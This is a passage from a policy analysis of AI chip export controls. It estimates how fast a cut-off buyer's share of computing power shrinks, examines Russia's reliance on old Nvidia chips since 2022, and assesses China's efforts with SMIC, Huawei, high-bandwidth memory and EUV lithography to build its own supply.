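If T is 10 months, a buyer that starts with 10 per cent has about 1.9 per cent after two years. The 10 months comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Epoch AI's latest figure is shorter, with sales of computing power doubling every nine months. That figure covers new sales, not the whole stock, but the stock grows at the same rate once sales have grown steadily for long enough. Epoch AI's separate estimate for total capacity, 2.6-fold growth in a year, is close to that rate.

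The value of T also depends on which rivals the buyer cares about. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips are better suited to that work than their raw speed suggests.

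Failures also reduce the buyer's own stock. About 9 per cent of GPUs fail each year, according to David Bader, a data scientist quoted in *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025). At that rate, a buyer that can't replace them has 83 per cent of its chips left after two years. The table applies both effects to a buyer that starts with 10 per cent.

| What grows | Growth per year | T in months | Share after two years | With 9% of chips failing each year |
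|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's total computing power since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 10 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Largest single data centre since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | 6 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 5.4 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

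Rivals' growth hurts the buyer more than chip failures do. Failures at 9 per cent a year have the same effect as shortening T from nine months to a little over eight. Bader's rate may also be too high. Goedecke, a software engineer who reviewed the evidence, cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. He also found an anonymous report of a university cluster that lost fewer than a fifth of its GPUs in six years, or under 4 per cent a year. But Amazon can order spare parts. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) used two and a half years of error records from Delta, a large research computer, to estimate that big systems need 5 to 20 per cent more chips than their work requires. An owner under embargo has to take those spares from its existing stock.

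A chip's age matters less to an owner cut off from new supply. Bader thinks a chip is useful for training for only 18 to 24 months, and for running models for another five years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that an older chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its work can earn. Both judgements assume that newer chips set the price of computing. A company that can't buy newer chips, and whose domestic customers can't easily go elsewhere, may run old ones for many years at a higher electricity bill.

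A stockpile, the usual protection for fuel buyers, is of limited use to chip buyers. A reactor owner needs two years' fuel to survive a two-year cut-off. If total computing power doubles every nine months, a chip owner that wants to keep its share for those two years needs 2^(24/9), or 6.3, times its present computing power when sales stop. For a company with 10,000 H100s at about 30,000 dollars each, the extra chips would cost about 1.6 billion dollars. It could use them immediately, while stored fuel sits idle, but it would also need the buildings and power to run them.

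Most reactor operators would hardly notice a nine-month gap in deliveries, but the same gap halves a chip buyer's share. When sales resume, the buyer has to purchase all the chips it missed while competing with customers who signed their contracts years ahead.

This arithmetic measures what a buyer loses as a competitor. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, or a ministry that uses it to translate documents, doesn't need a constant share of the world's computing power. Better methods also let old chips do more. Even if methods become only three times as efficient each year, a cluster that gets no new chips can after two years train a model that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start. A cut-off buyer therefore keeps improving in absolute terms, as long as its engineers can learn the new methods.

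### Whether sellers can reach chips already delivered

So far, chip buyers have kept what they bought, but whether that lasts depends on the design of future chips. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its processors contain no kill switch, after Chinese regulators questioned it about hidden controls. CBS News reports that Nvidia's tracking software supplies information for Commerce Department audits, but a chip still works after it has been located. If governments required the expiring permissions that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, owning a chip would become more like renting one.

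Sellers already have slower ways to limit the use of installed chips. They can refuse repairs, spare parts and updates to the software that researchers rely on. They can also make the next sale depend on how the buyer uses the chips it already owns, as the American rule of November 2026 does for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

Tarapur is a precedent for this. By 1982 the United States would no longer deliver the fuel it had agreed to supply, but it still disputed India's right to reprocess the fuel it had already delivered. Rao told parliament that France had no such objection.

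Renters are the most exposed because they own no chips that they could keep using after a cut-off. A cloud company can close an account the same day, so s drops to zero at once and s × 2^(−t/T) does not apply. Anyone who rents chips because no one will sell them therefore risks a sudden loss instead of a slow one.

### Russia since 2022

The United States and its allies cut Russia off from advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Margarita Konaev, a researcher on military AI, told Fortune (2022) a month later that the sanctions could hinder Russia's development of AI systems. Russia is the best case so far of cutting off a country that had already bought Nvidia chips and had competent engineers to run them.

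Russia's two leading AI developers, the bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, still used A100s in their leading supercomputers more than four years after the cut-off, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, an October 2026 Reuters story carried by KSL. An A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, by Epoch AI's conversion. Tom's Hardware reports that Sberbank also has some Chinese chips and stockpiled Western ones. The old chips were neither switched off nor replaced, which is roughly the assumption behind the arithmetic.

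Russia was never completely cut off, though. Importers brought in Nvidia servers through third countries without the maker's consent, a practice Russians call parallel import. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian IT specialist, told Reuters that equipment still arrives, but at a high price and only if the buyer can find someone who isn't afraid of sanctions. That route may now be closing. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026), a Russian trade report from late November, describes a sharp fall in deliveries of GPU servers, which used to number in the thousands. Earlier that month, Ukraine's foreign intelligence service claimed that only individual machines were getting through and that Russian companies were renting foreign cloud services instead. It put their spending on foreign IT services at 75 billion roubles in the second quarter of 2026, nearly a third more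 than before. The Ukrainian service has an obvious interest in reporting a shortage, and the two accounts may share a source, since both compare current deliveries with thousands earlier.

Sberbank has looked for another seller, as India did. In May 2026, during President Putin's visit to China, its chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to run Sberbank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips. But ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba wanted the same Huawei processors, according to Reuters (2026). Sberbank therefore has to compete with larger Chinese customers, whereas India's substitute suppliers had uranium to spare.

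Changing chip suppliers is also harder than changing fuel suppliers was at Tarapur, where the same American-built reactors could use French or Russian fuel. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, said in June 2026 that Nvidia's control of the CUDA platform was an even greater problem than buying chips. Sberbank's software ties it to Nvidia, which won't sell to it.

How far has all this set Russia back? Sberbank puts its lag behind American and Chinese leaders at up to nine months. The arithmetic suggests a longer one. Suppose a buyer started level with the leaders, and that better methods cut the computation for a given level of ability by a factor a each year while rivals' computing power grows by a factor g. After t months the frozen buyer is behind by

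L = t × ln g / (ln g + ln a)

March 2022 to October 2026 is 55 months. The lag would be about 25 months if g is 2.5 and a is 3, or about 16 months if a is 10. Russian companies were also not level at the start.

Sberbank's estimate may be flattering, since the bank sells an AI model. The parallel imports must have helped. Russian developers could also learn from the outputs of foreign models, or start from weights that Chinese and American companies have published, and those need no new chips. Any of these could explain the gap between nine months and sixteen, and each has a different implication. If copying explains it, a cut-off sets a follower back much less than a leader.

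Chips don't explain all of Russia's lag, although Gref called them the main reason. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Russia's repressive regulation would keep foreign partners away even without sanctions. Its example is Nebius, a company founded by Yandex's Arkady Volozh, which now sells computing power to Microsoft from the Netherlands. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, the Russian technology investor Stepan Gershuni told the New York Times that a serious competitor would need billions of dollars that Russian companies don't have.

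Electricity is short as well. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* reports that the Moscow region expected to add 66 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 instead of the 199 planned, and that Russia has about 1.8 gigawatts in total against 50.4 in the United States. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to both companies. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes the strikes as adding to existing shortages of chips and power. They took out about 11 per cent of national capacity, and repairs are expected to take up to six months. Because Russia can't order replacements, any chips destroyed are lost permanently.

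Ordinary use of AI in Russia has grown during the cut-off. Russian companies' use of GPUs in the cloud rose by 507 per cent in the year to the first half of 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. The GPU they used most was Nvidia's A4000, a modest workstation card. The growth started from a low base, so it is a poor guide to the scale of use, but it fits the distinction between using AI and competing to build the best of it. The cut-off seems to have hurt Russian companies trying to build leading AI much more than those that only wanted a chatbot for their customers.

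### How to measure the cost

Most of the uncertainty about Russia comes from not knowing how many chips it has. An inventory of Sberbank's and Yandex's processors by year of purchase, with the share still working, would give a failure rate for owners who can't get spare parts, which would replace Bader's. Knowing how much computation went into each version of GigaChat would show how much of Sberbank's progress came from its own chips and how much from better methods or other people's models.

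Even with both, Russia would remain a country at war. A cleaner comparison began in November 2026, when Malaysian companies began to need licences for chips that Indian companies can still buy freely. Neither country is at war or under a general embargo, and both had been planning data centres. Researchers could track how much computing power companies in each country add over the next two or three years, what they pay for it, and whether their customers move abroad. They would have to allow for companies with American parents, which are largely exempt, and for licences that Washington grants after a delay. If Malaysian companies lose little, perhaps because they find Chinese chips or get their licences, then supply dependence is mostly a nuisance to buyers of ordinary size. If their projects stall while India's go ahead, licensing delays will have stalled them within months, which the American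 refusal to supply fuel did not do to Tarapur in thirty years.

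## Whether a buyer shut out of the market can build its own supply

When the United States refused to supply Argentina with uranium, Argentina started its own enrichment plant. If a country denied AI chips could build its own chip factories, it would depend on the sellers' governments only until those factories opened. Otherwise, those governments have more power over chip buyers than the sellers of enriched uranium had over their customers. China is the main test, because no other excluded buyer has as much money, as many engineers or as large a home market.

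### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, can't buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns with the previous generation of equipment, immersion DUV, which shines deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. One exposure can print features of the 28-nanometre generation, and repeated exposures can take the same machine to 7 nanometres, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. (These figures name generations of chipmaking and no longer measure any part of the chip.) The foundry splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn, lining up each with the last. Each extra exposure adds processing steps, which make the wafer more expensive and add defects.

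SMIC has kept improving this way. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process. N+3 packs transistors more densely than SMIC's earlier 7-nanometre processes, but the processor is still much less efficient than its foreign rivals. TSMC is already producing chips at 2 nanometres.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026), a Russian trade report, repeats a rumour that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres is only 30 per cent. The figure means little without the size of the chip. If it refers to a phone processor of 1 square centimetre, the simple yield formula implies 1.2 defects per square centimetre, and almost no AI processor of 8 square centimetres would work. If it refers to the AI processor, the formula implies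 only 0.15 defects per square centimetre, fairly close to a good factory's rate. Huawei sells AI chips in large numbers, so if the rumour is true, the second reading is nearer the truth.

Estimates of SMIC's volume also differ. MForum.ru relays a Nikkei Asia report from February 2026 that China could process 20,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres and aimed for 100,000 within one or two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by a chip research firm, puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this conservative. Even the lower figure is enough for a substantial supply. With about sixty large processors on a wafer and a 30 per cent yield, a year's output is

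20,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.3 ≈ 4.3 million processors

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, joins two processors in one package, so this would be enough for about 2.2 million of them. But SMIC couldn't use all its advanced capacity for the 910C, because Huawei's phones and other Chinese chip designers need it too.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The most pessimistic assessment of Huawei is Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 report from the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire, a former State Department official, wants the export controls to stay and later criticized the approvals of H200 sales. According to TrendForce, he assumed for the sake of argument that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. He still found that Huawei's output, measured by computing power, would be a small and falling fraction of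 Nvidia's.

His shares imply that Nvidia's output grows more than twelvefold in two years, unless the average Huawei chip gets weaker. Epoch AI found that sales of AI computing power double every nine months, a rate that would give about sixfold growth over the same period. The last column of the table shows his figures recalculated at that rate, assuming the average Huawei chip stays the same.

| Year | Huawei chips assumed | Share of Nvidia's output, McGuire | Share if Nvidia grows 2.5-fold a year |
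|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% | 5% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% | 4% |

On the gentler assumption, Huawei roughly keeps pace, but at a twentieth of Nvidia's output. The assumed volumes may also be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expected 12 billion dollars of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from 7.5 billion. That is 60 per cent growth, while in McGuire's figures the number of chips grows by 150 per cent.

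Some of Huawei's past chips were not made in China. Lennart Heim, a co-author of Sastry's paper, estimated in 2025 that nearly three million processors TSMC had made for a Chinese intermediary probably ended up with Huawei. Chips built from that stock show what Huawei can design, but not what SMIC can produce.

Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, falls between Nvidia's H100 and H200 in performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei's plans showed that both versions of the 950 would have lower total processing performance than the 910C, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*. McGuire expected no Huawei chip better than the H200 before the Ascend 960, then due at the end of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei moved one version of the 960, the 960DT, up to the first quarter of 2027,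 according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. If Huawei keeps to that date, it will pass the H200 about three years after Nvidia released that chip.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 processors with optical cables and draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. China can probably supply the electricity, but every extra processor also uses up wafers and memory.

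Nobody seems to have published a count of Chinese makers' share of their home market in 2026, but in December 2025 TrendForce projected that they would take about half of the high-end AI chip market that year. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, whose firms were spending 30 per cent of their AI chip budgets on local chips and planned to raise this to 46 per cent within a year. Hardly any licensed H200s had reached China by then, so much of the other 70 per cent probably went on chips that the firms rented abroad or bought through unofficial channels. Many Chinese companies still seemed to prefer foreign chips when they could get them.

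### Memory

High-bandwidth memory may now constrain China's AI chip supply more than processors do. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to make enough processors to meet large domestic demand, but each one needs this memory, and the United States has barred the three big makers from selling it to China since December 2024. Chinese companies have turned to unofficial channels, where the memory can cost several times more.

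China's best hope is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory chips, which planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, by the end of 2026. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, based on two unnamed sources, puts its yield at 20 to 30 per cent, against around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. CXMT therefore has to make about four stacks for each usable one, and SK Hynix about one and a half. The gap on each layer is much smaller. In a twelve-layer stack, a yield of 25 per cent means that each layer has an 89 per cent chance of being sound and properly connected, and a yield of 70 per cent means 97 per cent. CXMT has to close that gap by tracing defects, which is slow work. In tests, its memory also performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

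In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei sells chips with memory of its own design but has not named the manufacturer. Some AI chips can run trained models on cheaper, ordinary memory, but training chips still need high-bandwidth memory, so the shortage hurts developers of new models more than companies that only use them.

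Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent in 2026 as memory costs rose. SMIC, the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre processors, has raised its prices too. A Chinese AI developer that switches to domestic chips avoids US export licensing but depends on a few domestic suppliers and on the Chinese government, which influences who gets their chips.

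### The EUV prototype

The most important machine SMIC lacks is the EUV scanner. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

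The team includes former ASML engineers, and Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. China recruited people who already had the tacit knowledge, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan (420,000 to 700,000 dollars), whereas Pakistan worked from Khan's incomplete plans. The team also depends on foreign parts. It salvages components from old ASML machines, buys others second-hand through intermediaries and uses restricted parts from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon.

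Optics are the largest known weakness. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machine has to focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss takes months to make these mirrors, and the Chinese team has struggled to match their precision.

By October 2026 there was no public sign that the prototype had produced a chip. That month a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report. Around the same time a start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair without switching it on. The company claimed that the source produced more than 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser and converted over 2 per cent of the laser's energy into EUV light. Those figures are consistent, since 2 per cent of 1,000 watts is 20 watts.

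A commercial machine needs about 500 watts. Weaker light takes longer to expose a wafer, so a 15-watt source would take over thirty times as long. Langdao also seems to have measured its light where the laser creates it, while ASML measures after the mirrors have lost some of it, so the true gap is wider, as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes. ASML's demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and the company introduced 250-watt sources for production in 2018 and 2019. At the same pace, Langdao would reach that stage in the late 2030s, although it promises a product in three to five years.

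Latecomers have an advantage. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China isn't starting from zero because commercial EUV machines already exist. But Korean experts quoted in ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years.

China is further along with the older DUV machines. A Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion systems in 2026, and chip factories are now testing them, according to DIGITIMES' *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). A month before that news, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had forecast commercial-scale production for the mid-2030s. Five machines are too few to refute the forecast, since ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). But they could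 matter a great deal if the United States persuaded the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling or servicing its older machines in China.

### Training on Chinese chips

A domestic chip frees a developer from foreign sellers only if the developer can train models on it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips after Chinese authorities encouraged it to. Technical problems kept interrupting the work, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the finished model.

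Ascend chips also run DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026. TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough* describes them as increasingly central to "powering" Chinese models, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek trained V4 on them. Researchers found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the weights of leading Chinese models, which suggests that much of the training still takes place on Nvidia hardware.

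Training on Ascend is possible, however. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Huawei knows its chips better than any customer does, and training an image generator is a smaller task than training a leading language model, so neither example shows that an ordinary developer could train a model on Ascend at the largest scale. Huawei's software is also much newer than Nvidia's, and engineers who run into a fault on an Ascend cluster have fewer people to ask.

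China's chip shortage would limit training less than it would limit serving hundreds of millions of users and running the many experiments behind each new model. If Huawei made two million chips in a year, it could fill twenty training clusters of 100,000 chips each.

### Whether mismanagement explains the failures

Hymans would expect trouble in a state where personal loyalty to the ruler counts for more than rules, and China's chip industry has had some major failures. The best known is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC. Its founders, who had no record in chipmaking, started it in 2017 and promised to invest 128 billion yuan in a plant for 14- and 7-nanometre chips. They hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, and bought an ASML machine, which they soon pledged as collateral for a bank loan. The money ran out, Chiang left in 2020, and the local government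 took over the unfinished plant.

In the summer of 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency began investigating Ding Wenwu, who ran the state's main chip investment fund, and several people who had managed its money. The authorities also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that the fund had backed. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

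Neither episode quite fits Hymans's account of rulers who meddle too much with competent engineers. HSMC's local backers supervised too little, which is closer to Braut-Hegghammer's account of weak state capacity. The same system also produced successes. Zhao's conglomerate founded the memory maker YMTC, which ranked third in the world in flash storage chip shipments in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung has licensed YMTC's patents. CXMT, another state-backed firm, earned a profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, though a worldwide memory shortage helped.

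China could absorb the failure of HSMC because it had other chipmakers, while Iraq had only one enrichment programme. Chinese chipmakers also have customers who can tell whether the product works, whereas nobody outside Iraq's programme could check its progress.

The EUV project is a better test of Hymans's argument because it is secret and has no customers yet. Its recruits work under false names. Cameras film the young graduates who take components apart, and Huawei isolates its chip teams from one another and keeps many of them on site during the week. Kampani blamed similar secrecy for part of Iraq's failure. But the Manhattan Project divided its workers in much the same way and succeeded, so secrecy alone is weak evidence that the EUV project will fail. The project also pays well, and the former ASML engineers seem to have had enough freedom to get a machine running.

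The pressure to announce progress is a more worrying sign for Beijing. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told the Korea Herald that state-backed research projects have to show results and that publicizing a prototype can attract funding. Hymans saw a similar concern with appearances as a problem in Iraq. Displaying a light source while it is switched off is at least consistent with such pressure, although a California start-up looking for investors might do the same.

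### Intel and Rapidus

Well-governed chipmakers also struggle with advanced processes. Intel planned its 10-nanometre process for about 2016 but reached volume production only in 2019, then announced another long delay with its next process in 2020. It had chosen to make the 10-nanometre chips with repeated DUV exposures instead of EUV, and struggled with the yield. SMIC is attempting much the same thing with less experience and restricted access to equipment. Intel had decades of leadership, professional managers and every supplier it wanted, so its trouble suggests that much of SMIC's difficulty comes from the task itself.

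Japan is also trying to build its own supply, but from a different starting point. Eight large companies founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido, although Japan's own foundries were many generations behind. By 2025 the government had promised it more than 1.7 trillion yen. Rapidus licensed the process from IBM, sent engineers to work with IBM in New York State and bought EUV machines from ASML. It showed its first working transistors in July 2025 and plans mass production in 2027.

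Rapidus has the equipment and foreign teachers that SMIC lacks, but a working transistor doesn't show whether it can mass-produce chips. If it misses its production date by years or can't reach a commercial yield, the hard part is tacit knowledge, and a Chinese EUV machine wouldn't quickly close SMIC's gap. If it succeeds, access to equipment and teachers matters more, and the controls on both are the main thing holding China back.

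### AI companies that design their own chips

An AI company can also reduce its dependence by designing its own chips. Google and Amazon already do, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would develop its own with Broadcom and install 10 gigawatts of them between late 2026 and the end of 2029. Designing a chip lets a company avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin and fit the hardware to its models. But TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips and reportedly OpenAI's as well, so these companies rely less on Nvidia but still depend on the foundry, the memory makers and the governments behind them.

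Tesla and SpaceX's TeraFab goes further because it would include a factory, although TSMC would run it under the terms TSMC's chairman described. Huawei has moved furthest up the supply chain. It designs chips, helps SMIC develop its processes and is building its own factories. It did this with the Chinese state's help after the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019, and it already had a large chip design business when it started. No American AI developer has had a comparable reason to try.

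### Whether export controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency

The blockade sped up China's chip programme, according to IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025). SMIC's recovery seems to support this. It used 68 per cent of its capacity in early 2023 and 94 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue passed 3 billion dollars. Tom's Hardware attributes most of the recovery to export controls, because Chinese companies that can't use TSMC have no alternative to SMIC for advanced processors.

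The surge is weaker evidence than it looks. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said it came mostly from AI-related chips other than processors, such as power-management chips and parts for optical cables. Factories can make many of these with older equipment, and the worldwide boom in data centres would have raised demand for them even without controls.

Lithography is better evidence. SMIC and CXMT are among the Chinese companies due to get the first domestic immersion machines. Both have bought from ASML for years and had little reason to risk their yields on an untried supplier before the restrictions. The Chinese machine-builder now has demanding customers to learn from. According to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, ASML's finance chief has argued that a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would push China to build its own equipment.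 ASML has a stake in this argument because it would lose sales under tighter controls, but it also knows the Chinese market better than most.

The strongest evidence that a buyer shut out of the market struggles to build its own supply comes from people close to China's EUV project, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of US policy. They told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018 and never got it. With EUV it would almost certainly be making better chips, and CXMT would have fewer problems if it could buy the equipment its rivals use.

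China's ambition also predates most of the controls. It set up its state chip fund in 2014 and began its drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019. Beijing held back imports of H200s in 2026 after Washington had approved them, so it evidently wanted local chips whether or not foreign ones were available. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article, cites industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever the United States does. A state newspaper has reason to print that view, but the view undercuts the claim that the controls caused the shift.

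Both sides can be partly right because there are two kinds of export control. Refusing to sell China finished chips encourages substitution by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Withholding equipment and memory slows substitution by keeping those chipmakers small and their yields low, so far by enough that they cannot meet demand. The risk for Washington is that the protected Chinese suppliers eventually become good enough to do without the equipment they were refused. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, which suggests that this could take a long time.

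### Compared with a centrifuge programme

According to Kemp, a country that was refused enriched uranium could enrich its own with the simple centrifuge of the 1960s. The table compares that centrifuge with the EUV machine, which is only one of the things an advanced chip factory needs.

| | Simple centrifuge plant | ASML's EUV programme | China's EUV project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians | Over 44,000 in the whole company | Thousands of engineers |
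| Cost | About $20 million | Over €6 billion in research | Not public |
| Suppliers | No foreign help or controlled goods needed | About 790 for its products in 2019 | State institutes, salvaged ASML parts, Japanese components |
| Years | About two to a working machine | 18 from first prototype to first commercial chips | Prototype in 2025, chips in 2028 at the earliest |

A single ASML machine costs around 250 million dollars, more than twelve times Kemp's estimate for the whole centrifuge plant. Kemp's figures describe what a plant would need, while ASML's include the cost of inventing the technology, but the gap is so large that it is fairly safe to conclude the chip equipment costs more. A government that refuses to sell advanced chips has more leverage over buyers than one that refused to sell enriched uranium, because most countries could have built a centrifuge, while only China is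 making a serious attempt to replace the whole chip supply chain.

Suppliers have a much weaker hold on buyers of older chips. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium, but AI developers can do useful work on 7-nanometre chips, and better methods steadily reduce the number of chips they need. China no longer depends on foreign suppliers for many ordinary uses of AI, but it still does for training the best models and serving them widely.

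### What would settle the matter

Several developments over the next few years should show how temporary China's dependence is, starting with high-bandwidth memory. If CXMT raises its HBM3E yield from about 25 to 50 per cent during 2027, it can make twice as many usable stacks from the same wafers, and Huawei's output should rise. If the yield stays where it is, SMIC's extra wafers will add little to that output.

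The second is a leading Chinese language model from a developer other than Huawei, which documents that it did all the training on domestic chips. A technical report that gives the number of chips, the failures and the share of time spent on useful work, as Meta's did for Llama 3, would be harder to fake than a press release.

Lithography will take longer to judge. Domestic DUV machines will count as a success once SMIC uses them for ordinary production and the Shanghai company delivers dozens a year. EUV will count as a success if the Shenzhen prototype produces a working chip by 2030 and is followed by a machine whose optics and light source contain no salvaged parts. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. If China took as long, it would reach that point in 2043. If it took half as long, it would get there in 2034, nearly twelve years after the controls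 of October 2022.
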